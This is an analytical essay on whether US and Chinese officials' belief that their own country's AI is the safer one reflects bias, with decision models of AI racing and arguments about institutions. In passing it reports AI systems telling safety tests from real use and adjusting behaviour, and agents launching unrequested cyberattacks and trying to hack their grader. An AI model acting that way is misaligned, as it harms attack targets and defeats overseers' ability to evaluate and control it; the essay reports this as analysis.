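# National positive illusions and overconfidence in states' judgments of their own safety

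## The belief that one's own country is the safe one

Positive illusions are three common biases in how people see themselves: an inflated view of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future. Psychologists documented them in individuals during the 1970s and 1980s. Political scientists later applied the idea to governments, mainly to explain why leaders go to war despite bad odds. The idea is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because the United States and China lead that field, and officials in both countries describe their own country's AI as benign and the other's as a menace. It is an open question how much of that conviction is bias and how much is a fair reading of two very different states.

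The belief is that advanced AI would do less harm if one's own country built it first than if a rival did. People can hold it while thinking AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, and without thinking their own country leads in the technology. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of American adults put China ahead in AI and only 12% put their own country ahead, though 43% called US leadership extremely or very important.

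Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, stated the belief bluntly on his podcast. He asked Elon Musk how likely a machine takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films was, and Musk said 10 to 20 percent within ten years. Cruz replied that if killer robots were coming, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese," a remark the trade magazine Government Technology reported as a quip.

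China's Ministry of National Defense has also invoked *The Terminator*. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a ministry spokesman, about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang warned that such conduct could bring the film's dystopia to life, and contrasted it with a China that upholds "the principle of AI for good" and wants all weapon systems under human control. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

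Scholars call it a mirror image when two rivals each see themselves as peaceful and the other as aggressive. These remarks come close, except that American politicians say their country has to be first, while Chinese spokespeople reject the idea of a race. According to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, and claimed a "people-centered approach" for China. Beijing is publicly claiming virtue, and it is an inference that it also thinks China should therefore be first. Statements like these are also better evidence of what governments want others to believe than of what the officials themselves expect.

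### From persons to nations

The psychologists Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reserved the word "illusion" for a lasting pattern of error in one direction. To show that someone has an illusion, a researcher needs something to compare the belief with. In some experiments, researchers tell people how they did on a task and later check what they remember. People tend to remember having done better than they did. Researchers can also compare people's views of themselves with those of observers. When onlookers watched students work together in groups, the students rated themselves more favourably, on traits such as warmth, than the onlookers did.

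Sometimes arithmetic is enough to show that people are wrong. If most people say they drive better than the median driver, some of them must be mistaken. This doesn't hold for the mean, because a few terrible drivers can lower it enough for most people to beat it. The arithmetic also doesn't identify who is wrong, which matters a good deal when the group consists of two countries.

Taylor and Brown drew their evidence for an exaggerated sense of control from gambling experiments, in which people behaved as though they had more influence over dice they threw themselves than over dice someone else threw for them. As evidence of unrealistic optimism, they cited surveys in which people rated their own chances of a good salary as higher than their peers', and their own risk of a car accident or an illness as lower. They also argued that such illusions are good for mental health, a claim that has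 drawn a lot of criticism. The psychology blog Replication Index, for instance, reports that the benefit is much easier to find when people rate their own well-being than when people close to them rate it. That dispute hardly matters for applying the idea to nations, which depends on whether the illusions are common and whether they extend from individuals to countries.

Dominic Johnson, in *Overconfidence and War*, argues that they do scale up. States are no more rational than people, in Johnson's account, and people exaggerate their own virtue, their ability to control events and their prospects. Each of these has an obvious counterpart in the talk about AI:

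- **Virtue.** Our government means well, so it will use a powerful system well.
- **Control.** Our engineers and officials will keep the system in hand.
- **Invulnerability.** Accidents happen in other countries' programmes, and our side will win the race besides.

Two related terms describe how people inflate the virtue of their own group. In-group favouritism is judging one's own group more kindly than another on the same evidence. Taylor and Brown note that people see their own group as better even when experimenters create the groups on almost no basis. Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is exceptional and does not get the recognition it deserves. A citizen can favour their own country without feeling this grievance.

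The idea that individual overconfidence extends to states is still a hypothesis. A driver who overrates his driving is judging something he does every day, whereas a senator who trusts American AI is judging the work of strangers. Governments employ people to challenge their leaders' views, which may correct a leader's excessive optimism, but they also promote confident people, which may make it worse.

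Overconfidence can mean overrating one's performance, overrating one's rank among others, or being too certain of one's judgments. The belief that one's own country's AI is the safer one is a judgment of rank, so if it is mistaken, the error is mainly one of overrating rank. A person who holds the belief with 99% certainty may also be too certain.

### What "safe" can mean

Someone who calls American AI safe may mean that Americans intend no harm with it, that American engineers build it well, or that the people in command will still be able to steer or stop it once it is more capable than they are. Trust researchers draw part of this distinction when they separate benevolence trust (that a system and its makers mean well) from competence trust (that the system works well). A surgeon whose hands shake, for example, may deserve benevolence trust but not competence trust.

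Cruz usually focuses on the intentions of whoever controls AI. In remarks that News From The States reported, he said the winner's values will "suffuse" AI, so a Chinese victory would bring surveillance, propaganda and control. This is a worry about misuse, in which the people in command use AI badly. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent was for loss of control, in which AI causes harm by doing what nobody in command wants. Cruz's answer makes sense only for misuse. An American might reasonably prefer a killer robot that obeys American orders, but if the robot obeys nobody, its nationality makes no difference to its victims.

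Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why developers' good intentions offer little protection. It is difficult to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers actually have, which is known as the alignment problem. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Even when a system behaves well in training, many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and its makers may not learn which one they have instilled until conditions change. Such a system could do enormous damage without being hostile to anyone, by consuming resources that people need, much as people building a dam might flood an anthill.

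So a person who expects much less harm from American AI than from Chinese AI needs a different argument for each kind of harm. The character of the two governments can support the argument about misuse, but the argument about loss of control has to be that American engineering and oversight are better, or that the United States would take more time over them. Jiang's statement has the same weakness from the Chinese side. Jiang did raise loss of control, calling it technological runaway, but offered a principle as reassurance, which is evidence about China's intentions rather than its engineering or oversight.

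### When a gap is a bias

The own-rival gap is the harm a person expects if the rival builds advanced AI first, minus the harm the same person expects if their own country does. A positive gap is not in itself a bias, just as it is not a bias for a patient to prefer the surgeon with the lower death rate. States differ in their laws, engineers and records, so they are unlikely to be equally safe with a dangerous technology. Calling the gap an illusion requires showing that it is larger than the evidence warrants, or that it would exist whatever the evidence was, and three tests can help to show this.

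*Calibration against outcomes.* Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the statements to which a person gives 90%, nine in ten should prove true. This is the most direct test of overconfidence, but it needs many forecasts with known results, because a person who was 95% sure and turned out wrong once may have been unlucky. The first arrival of superhuman AI will happen at most once, so anyone using this test has to look at other predictions states have made about themselves, such as their prospects in war or the safety of their reactors.

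In a label-swap experiment, people judge the same act or system, and the researcher changes only the country named. If approval rises when the name changes, people's judgments depend partly on the name. It is harder to tell whether they should, because a country's name carries information about its past conduct, and a careful judge who knew nothing else would use it. The test gives the clearest result when the description already includes everything people might infer from the name.

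Johnson observes that opponents rarely go to war without thinking they can win, and one of them must be wrong. These incompatible expectations of success are called mutual optimism. AI may make it more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could enter a conflict each believing its chances were good.

This third test does not settle the matter for AI, even though each side thinks itself the safe one, because "harm" is ambiguous. Suppose an American official and a Chinese official each expect more harm if the other's country gets there first in AI than if their own does, and each puts the gap at 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (catastrophe). If both mean harm to humanity, there is one true figure for each outcome, so the true gaps are opposites and sum to zero. The officials' gaps sum to 0.70, so their combined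 error is 0.70. All of that error could be the American's, all of it could be the Chinese official's, or they could share it.

If each official is talking only about harm to their own nation, they don't contradict each other. An AI that serves American power could leave Americans secure and Chinese people exposed, and a Chinese one could do the opposite, so both officials could be right. Politicians seldom say whether they mean harm to their own nation or to everybody. Cruz's preference about robots reads most naturally as a claim about Americans. Mao spoke of AI as a force for good "and for all", which is a claim about everybody, and claims of that kind can contradict each other.

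### What the gap does to the case for racing

The size of the gap can determine whether a country should race. In an invented example, *a* is the expected harm if one's own side is first and *b* is the expected harm if the rival is first, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Racing raises one's own chance of being first from *w₀* to *w₁*, but it also adds *d* to the expected harm whichever side wins, because hurried developers take less care.

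Without racing, expected harm is *w₀a* + (1 − *w₀*)*b*. With racing, it is *w₁a* + (1 − *w₁*)*b* + *d*. Subtract one from the other, and racing lowers expected harm only if

(*w₁* − *w₀*)(*b* − *a*) > *d*.

The second bracket is the own-rival gap. Take *a* = 0.05, *w₀* = 0.5, *w₁* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.05, and let only the view of the rival vary:

| Harm if rival is first (*b*) | Gap (*b* − *a*) | Left side | Expected harm without racing | Expected harm with racing |
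|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.225 | 0.205 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.035 | 0.1375 | 0.1525 |

With a gap of 0.35, racing looks right. Halve the gap and it looks wrong, although nothing about the technology has changed.

All three positive illusions would bias this calculation in the same direction. An inflated sense of virtue makes *a* too small, which widens the gap. An exaggerated sense of control makes *d* too small, and optimism about winning makes *w₁* − *w₀* too large. Even modest errors can change the result because two of them multiply. Reducing both the gap and the improvement in the odds by a fifth lowers the left side from 0.07 to about 0.045, which is less than *d*.

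A very dark view of the rival also favours racing, because a higher *b* widens the gap. Someone who sets *b* at 1, so that a rival's victory counts as outright catastrophe, would accept any *d* up to 0.19. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

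Not everyone accepts that *d* is positive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead would let it slow down for safety work at the dangerous moment. In the terms of the example, winning by a wide margin would reduce *a*, perhaps by more than racing adds. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the leader actually slowing down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US administration would, since it has shown little concern for alignment. They also expect racing to cut the time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and encourage secrecy.

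The example also leaves out the rival's reply. If the rival has the mirror-image numbers, makes the same calculation and races too, the odds go back to 0.5 but the added risk remains. Each side then faces an expected harm of at least 0.275, compared with 0.225 if neither had raced. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure. It can arise even when both countries accurately judge the harm to their own people.

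*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains an exchange that illustrates this belief. A journalist asked about reports that American officials were discussing AI tools to probe China's power grids for weaknesses. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had justified the plan as a response to China's "lack of guardrails". Mao Ning, the spokesperson, answered that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

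The belief has three main explanations. It may be a national illusion, in which people extend their flattering view of themselves to their country, almost regardless of the evidence. It may reflect real differences between states, since courts, elections and a free press restrain some governments much more than others. Or it may come from uncertainty and self-interest. Nobody can verify a rival's intentions or safeguards, so it is prudent to assume the worst, and some of the people who describe the threat stand to gain from it.

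## The view that the belief is a national illusion

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on who would win could settle on roughly the terms a war would produce and avoid fighting. On this reasoning, rational states should agree about their relative power and stay at peace. In his 2004 book, Dominic Johnson argues that positive illusions prevent this agreement. Leaders overestimate themselves, underestimate their adversaries and fight against unreasonable odds. He traces this pattern in the First World War and Vietnam, and argues that milder illusions left room for peace at Munich and in the Cuban missile crisis.

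Applied to AI, the thesis predicts that American and Chinese officials would each trust their own country's AI more even if both countries' AI were equally safe. The thesis is attractive because it explains both convictions with a single cause. If both sides mean harm to humanity, a difference between their political systems can justify at most one conviction, and the other still needs an explanation. However, Johnson's illusions are mostly about oneself, while the belief about AI also includes a negative view of the rival.

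### Why biases may help hawks

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) listed the biases that psychologists had found over the previous few decades and noticed that nearly all of them favour hawks. By hawks they meant people who are suspicious and aggressive in a conflict and slow to trust the other side when it is time to settle. They imagined a leader listening to two advisers, a hawk and a dove. They accepted that the hawk is sometimes right, but argued that biases make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants.

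Optimism is the most familiar item on the list. People who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though about a third of such businesses succeed. This is partly because people forget about the competition and underrate their rivals' skill. Expertise doesn't prevent overconfidence, since financial analysts making predictions in their own field overrated their judgments as much as students did.

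The illusion of control is just as easy to produce. In one experiment, researchers gave people a button and told them to make a particular colour appear on a screen. The participants believed they had substantial control, though a computer determined the colours. According to Kahneman and Renshon, this illusion leads each side in a contest to think the result depends mostly on its own actions, even when the other side's actions matter just as much. Stress makes people prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even when those strategies produce worse results.

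The fundamental attribution error, as social psychologists call it, does the most to make the rival look bad. People explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The experimenters told some readers that the writers had chosen their side and others that the writers had had no choice. This made only a minor difference, and readers in both groups took the essays as a guide to what the writers really thought.

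People are more forgiving of themselves than of others. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon says that policymakers often attribute a rival's aggression to deep hostility but excuse their own provocations as the result of being "pushed into a corner". He and Kahneman point to 1914, when the leaders of every nation about to go to war thought themselves much less hostile than their adversaries.

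When a disliked rival does something good, the error reverses, and people credit the circumstances and say that the rival had no choice. Interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria found both patterns. An official who reasons this way will think the hawks were right whatever the rival does. He will take a refusal to compromise as confirming their view of the rival's character, and a compromise as showing that pressure worked.

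People also rate an offer lower when it comes from an adversary, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Governments also tend to assume that their good intentions are obvious. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state during the Korean War, insisted in his memoirs that China's leaders could not have doubted the peaceful intentions of the UN forces as they advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border. China had already warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

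A less familiar bias may matter more for AI than any of these. Researchers described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. If it continued, players would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between them in advance. Most people (74%) chose the sure $30. But the $30 was sure only if the game continued, so the choice was really between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When researchers presented it that way, 58% preferred the $45.

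Kahneman and Renshon call this pseudo-certainty, and see it in the Israeli hawks who opposed returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Keeping the Sinai would certainly help if war came, but the hawks gave too little weight to the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. An official who made the same mistake about AI would focus on how terrible it would be to lose a race to China and overlook how likely it is that China is racing. This application to AI is an inference, since the experiments were about money.

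The rest of the list has a similar weakness, because the experiments had nothing to do with international conflict. Kahneman and Renshon offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders believed at the time, and admit they found "no deep reason" why biases should favour hawks. They also note that unrealistic optimism may vary by culture, since one study found much less of it among Japanese people than among Canadians. This is a reason not to assume that Chinese officials have the same illusions as American ones, although the Japanese result may not apply to China.

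The blog post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* criticizes Kahneman and Renshon for never checking whether each bias on their list could also make people too dovish. The criticism is fair, since they concede that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiating a peaceful settlement.

### From a person to a state

Laboratory subjects don't make national policy, so the argument needs several more steps.

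Selection can also make leaders overconfident, even when the officials they are chosen from are not overconfident on average. Christopher Shea, reviewing Johnson in the New York Times Magazine, noted that leaders are unusually ambitious and, by definition, have had few recent professional setbacks. Suppose ten officials estimate the chance that their country could keep an advanced AI under control. Their guesses run from 52% to 88% in steps of four points, and their average matches the true figure of 70%. If one of the three most confident is chosen at random to lead, the leader's estimate will be 84% on average.

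Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI developers, known as the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

Advisers may not catch a leader's mistakes. Kahneman and Renshon cite research suggesting that people find it harder to abandon a failing project when they decide as a group, or when the person who started it stays in charge. Extra thought may not help either. Players of a computer game who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them, and this kind of rumination also makes people more confident in their mistaken judgments. Imagining a rival's motives is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job, although analysts have far more evidence than the players did.

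Leaders also have to sell their policies, and may convince themselves in the process. In praising Johnson's book, Rosabeth Moss Kanter of Harvard Business School wrote of arrogance that causes leaders "to believe their own propaganda". Something similar may have happened with AI. Technology companies spent years invoking a race with China to support everything from military contracts to lighter regulation. Many of the most influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley now treat that race as simple fact, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer.

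Good feedback would correct the illusion. People usually demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but experienced traders of sports memorabilia show much less of this bias. They make the same kind of deal repeatedly and soon learn what a mistake costs. Leaders get less of this feedback, since they may face one major war or none and can usually blame somebody else for the outcome.

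Teaching people about their biases reduces them less reliably than experience does. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that a warning about overconfidence reduced it in a negotiation exercise, but that making people aware of the attribution error made it worse in another experiment. If the same is true of officials, it will be easier to talk them out of excessive faith in their own engineers than out of excessive suspicion of the other side's engineers.

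The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Psychologists have replicated the findings about individuals many times, but the idea that leaders come to believe their own propaganda rests mainly on interpretations of particular leaders. Governments also contain ambitious people who would gain from exposing a colleague's mistake.

### Why AI would suit the bias

If overconfidence is most likely to thrive where results are slow and ambiguous, AI offers close to ideal conditions for it. AI is hard to count, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The most advanced systems can frequently tell a safety test from real use, and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so a clean result reassures their makers more than it should.

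Nobody has experienced the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so nobody has learned from getting it wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction for now. They also worry that apparent success in controlling less advanced systems will make governments and companies complacent. They compare this with nuclear weapons. There has been no nuclear war so far, and states behave as if deterrence will work forever, but Rendall and colleagues think it is almost certain to fail in the long run.

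Complacency of this kind can't by itself produce the belief that one's own AI is the safe one. An official who overlooks the risk of losing control will probably overlook it in both countries. If the official misses 0.1 of the expected harm in each, both estimates are 0.1 too low, but the difference between them is correct. Only a bias that treats the two countries differently, as the attribution error does, can widen that difference. Complacency still makes racing look less harmful than it is, because the official also misses the danger that haste adds.

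AI might eventually correct some of these errors. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems could be less prone than people to emotion and misperception, and so reduce miscalculation between states. They also quote James Johnson (not Dominic), who writes on AI and nuclear strategy and warns that systems trained partly on human data will absorb the biases of the states and designers behind them.

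### What the critics of the race claim

Critics of an AI race have made specific charges of illusion, mostly without using psychological research. Rendall and colleagues write about complacency and about people who probably believe their own narratives, but they don't draw on the research into biases. None of the critics discussed here measured a bias in AI policymakers. Connecting their arguments with Johnson or Kahneman is an inference from older work.

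Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: the United States could lose, the competition could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They also doubt that China is racing. They quote "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

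Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out some of the evidence in The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers are unconvinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is imminent. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing mainly wants AI to spread through the economy. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, puts Chinese spending on AI at $50 to $80 billion a year, against more than a trillion dollars in the United States (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*).

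Transformer comes closest to a psychological explanation. It argues that American policymakers and technology leaders have projected their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China. This mistake is not on Kahneman and Renshon's list. People who project in this way assume that a rival shares their ambitions, and then find those ambitions sinister because a foreign country holds them.

The critics are less independent of one another than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues also rely on. The critics' evidence is also mostly about what Beijing announces and funds openly, but the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

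Even if the critics are right that China isn't racing, that is little evidence of how much harm a Chinese victory would do. But it could still undo the case for a race. In the invented example in the previous section, racing raised one side's odds of being first from 0.5 to 0.7, and a gap of 0.35 was enough to justify it. If the rival is hardly competing, the odds might be 0.8 without racing and 0.9 with it. With the same gap, the benefit falls to 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, which is less than the added risk of 0.05.

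Two of Rendall's co-authors went further in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and questioned whether the winner could dominate the losers at all. If it couldn't, a rival's victory would do less harm, and the gap itself would shrink.

Believing in the race may also cause it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to compete if the story becomes widely believed, and Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a collection of essays published at Cambridge. Kahneman and Renshon had already written that beliefs in an adversary's hostility tend to be self-fulfilling.

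The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does not depend on national illusions. The paper assumes that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, and argues that such states should not race to build superintelligence. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival who believed this would have reason to attack before the project was complete. Losing control of something that powerful would threaten the country that built it. The few people in command of it would also gain an enormous advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

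They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs to one side come to this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so a government needs very little trust in its rival to choose it. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 1/2, and a government that put *p* at 0.4 when the evidence supported 0.6 would race by mistake.

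Katzke and Futerman don't discuss psychology, but the attribution error and reactive devaluation would both lower *p*. Transformer describes what looks like a case of reactive devaluation. Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, and Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, claimed that lawmakers calling for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. But someone who lobbies against regulation might say that without any bias about China.

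An exaggerated sense of control would distort a different estimate, that of a state's risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If the 10% should have been 25%, it has made the wrong choice.

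### Whether the bias might be useful

Johnson later qualified his own thesis, arguing in *Strategic Instincts* (2020) that biases can help states as well as hurt them. Overconfidence about the odds, for example, helped George Washington persist in a war that a less confident leader might have abandoned. Britain in the 1930s would have done better to attribute Hitler's conduct to his character, a point that Kahneman and Renshon also concede. If such biases have often helped, it seems hasty to treat them as defects.

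This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2004 book already allowed that natural selection may have favoured overconfidence for improving performance in combat and helping people to bluff. In an invented example, a state overrates its strength and claims ten prizes, each worth 4, that a more accurate state would leave alone. The other side backs down six times and fights four times, and the overconfident state loses every fight and 3 points with each one. It gains 24 and loses 12, for a net gain of 12. If it loses 10 points in each fight instead, it has a net loss of 16.

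A belief can also be biased even if it is useful. The entrepreneurs who gave themselves an 80% chance were mistaken as a group, even if some of them would never have opened a business without that confidence. *Strategic Instincts* therefore supports the illusion explanation by giving a reason for the illusions to last, but it counts against assuming that a state would always be better off without them.

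The benefits of overconfidence are unlikely to extend to advanced AI. Confidence helps by intimidating an opponent or by keeping one's own side going, and it might do both in a contest with China over chips or markets. But an AI that has escaped control will not back down because its makers were confident. Habitually making bold bets also benefits a state overall only if it survives the bets it loses.

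## The view that the belief reflects real differences between states

Judges, reporters and voters could stop an American president who tried to use AI against his critics. China's leaders face no competitive elections, and the Communist Party controls the courts and the press. Many people who trust American AI more than Chinese AI would give this difference as their reason. If it is a good reason, the own-rival gap could reflect a fair judgment even if officials have every bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list.

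Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argued this in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He ranked the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power, based on their access to advanced AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, with "hands down the clearest path" to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, and democracies with advanced AI second.

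### The argument in steps

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression, and some of those people refuse. Amodei's main worry is that AI could do the work instead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. Where the reluctance of soldiers and police is the main restraint on a ruler, AI could remove it, but a country with independent courts and real elections would still have those. His American examples of legal limits include the constitutional limits on searches and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in domestic policing.

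Open societies are also more likely to hear about their mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from famines. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, one of the worst in history, local officials exaggerated their harvests and no newspaper contradicted them. At its peak, according to Sen, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. An AI programme whose engineers were afraid to report a bad test result could go wrong in a similar way.

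In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Bill Drexel argues that China has a "deficient safety culture" despite its government's regulations, and that this is probably a greater source of catastrophic risk from AI than any failure of diplomacy or of industry forums. He concludes that outcompeting China in spreading AI around the world may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. Drexel's claim is about accidents, whereas most versions of the argument are about intentions.

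China's record also supports this view. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. It adds that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and to hack foreign companies and governments, and that Chinese surveillance technology has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. A government that has used weaker AI in these ways will probably use stronger AI similarly. This inference doesn't depend on national vanity, since people in Brazil or Switzerland could make it too.

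Repression at home does not by itself endanger foreigners, so the argument also needs a reason to expect harm abroad. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered one in a July 2024 Washington Post article on who will control the future of AI. He wrote that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies in the United States and elsewhere to share user data, and would build cyberweapons to use against other countries (extracts in Axios, 2024). The alternative he described was a coalition led by the United States that would spread the benefits of AI, and he wrote that "there is no third option." *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024) also quotes this passage.

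In "The free world must prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to end dissent permanently. He said that he valued democracy because he did not know what the right values were, and a free society can keep correcting itself. This argument is stronger than a claim that Americans have superior values, because it doesn't require Americans to be especially virtuous.

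Chinese writers make the matching case for China, and they also argue from past conduct. *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), published by China's foreign ministry, lists American wars, interventions and surveillance abroad. On this view, the country to fear is the one that has most often used its power against others, regardless of its constitution.

### What its holders think now

Amodei still holds the central belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." But he has become much more worried about his own side. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, though he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023.

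Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He also proposed that democracies coordinate on limits and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

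Altman also called for AI pacing in September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026). By October he was describing two ways AI could go wrong: loss of control and an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety. He said it would be unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. He still wanted the United States to lead, but he didn't want only Americans to benefit. These remarks come from 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Politico interview. In 2024 he had warned mainly about foreign autocrats, but some of the danger he now describes comes from within the United States.

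These revisions are hard to explain as people simply flattering their own side. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accused Anthropic and Amodei of dogma and of refusing to consider contradictory evidence. That seems too strong a charge against Amodei, who ranks democracies second on his list of dangers and has publicly changed his mind about slowing down. But the revisions don't show that the gap in worry between the two countries' AI is the right size, since becoming equally more worried about both leaves it unchanged.

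### Do democracies judge better?

If open institutions correct mistakes, democracies should make fewer bad decisions about other dangerous things, such as war. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam tested this in *Democracies at War* (2002), using wars between states from 1816 to the late 1980s, excluding draws. Democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started, or 93%. Dictatorships won about 60% of theirs, and regimes in between won 58%.

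Reiter and Stam offered two explanations. The first is that elected leaders choose their wars carefully because voters punish defeat, and that public debate gives these leaders better information about their chances. The second is that democratic soldiers fight with more initiative. Only the first is relevant to AI, since it implies that elected governments are less likely to deceive themselves about the risks they take.

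Fifteen wars is a small sample, and if two of the victories had been defeats, the democracies' success rate would have been 80%. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, counting draws and separating the states that started a war from those that joined it later, and found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. He also pointed to Vietnam, where Lyndon Johnson escalated the war partly for domestic political reasons, despite serious doubts about winning.

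Autocracies also differ from one another. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks sorted them by whether one person dominates the regime or other members of the elite can restrain him, and by whether that elite is civilian or military. Dictators who dominated their regimes were the most likely to start military conflicts. Civilian regimes with an elite that could restrain the leader were no more likely to start them than democracies were. Dominant dictators also tended to do worse in their wars and to stay in power after losing. Saddam Hussein, whose subordinates were afraid to contradict him, invaded Kuwait in 1990 and met a coalition that he could not defeat.

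Post-Mao China belonged in this last, cautious group. It may not belong there now, because Xi Jinping has gathered much more power and China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. Weeks's evidence suggests that American officials should care more about how many people can safely tell Xi he is wrong than about China being an autocracy.

In any case, winning wars does not make a state benign. A state that starts only the wars it can win has judged its own strength accurately, but it may still treat the people it defeats badly.

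### Misuse by a government

The institutional argument is strongest on misuse, since constitutions exist to prevent governments from abusing power. But AI weakens the checks this argument relies on. Amodei concedes that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could use them to get around its safeguards, and that some of those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

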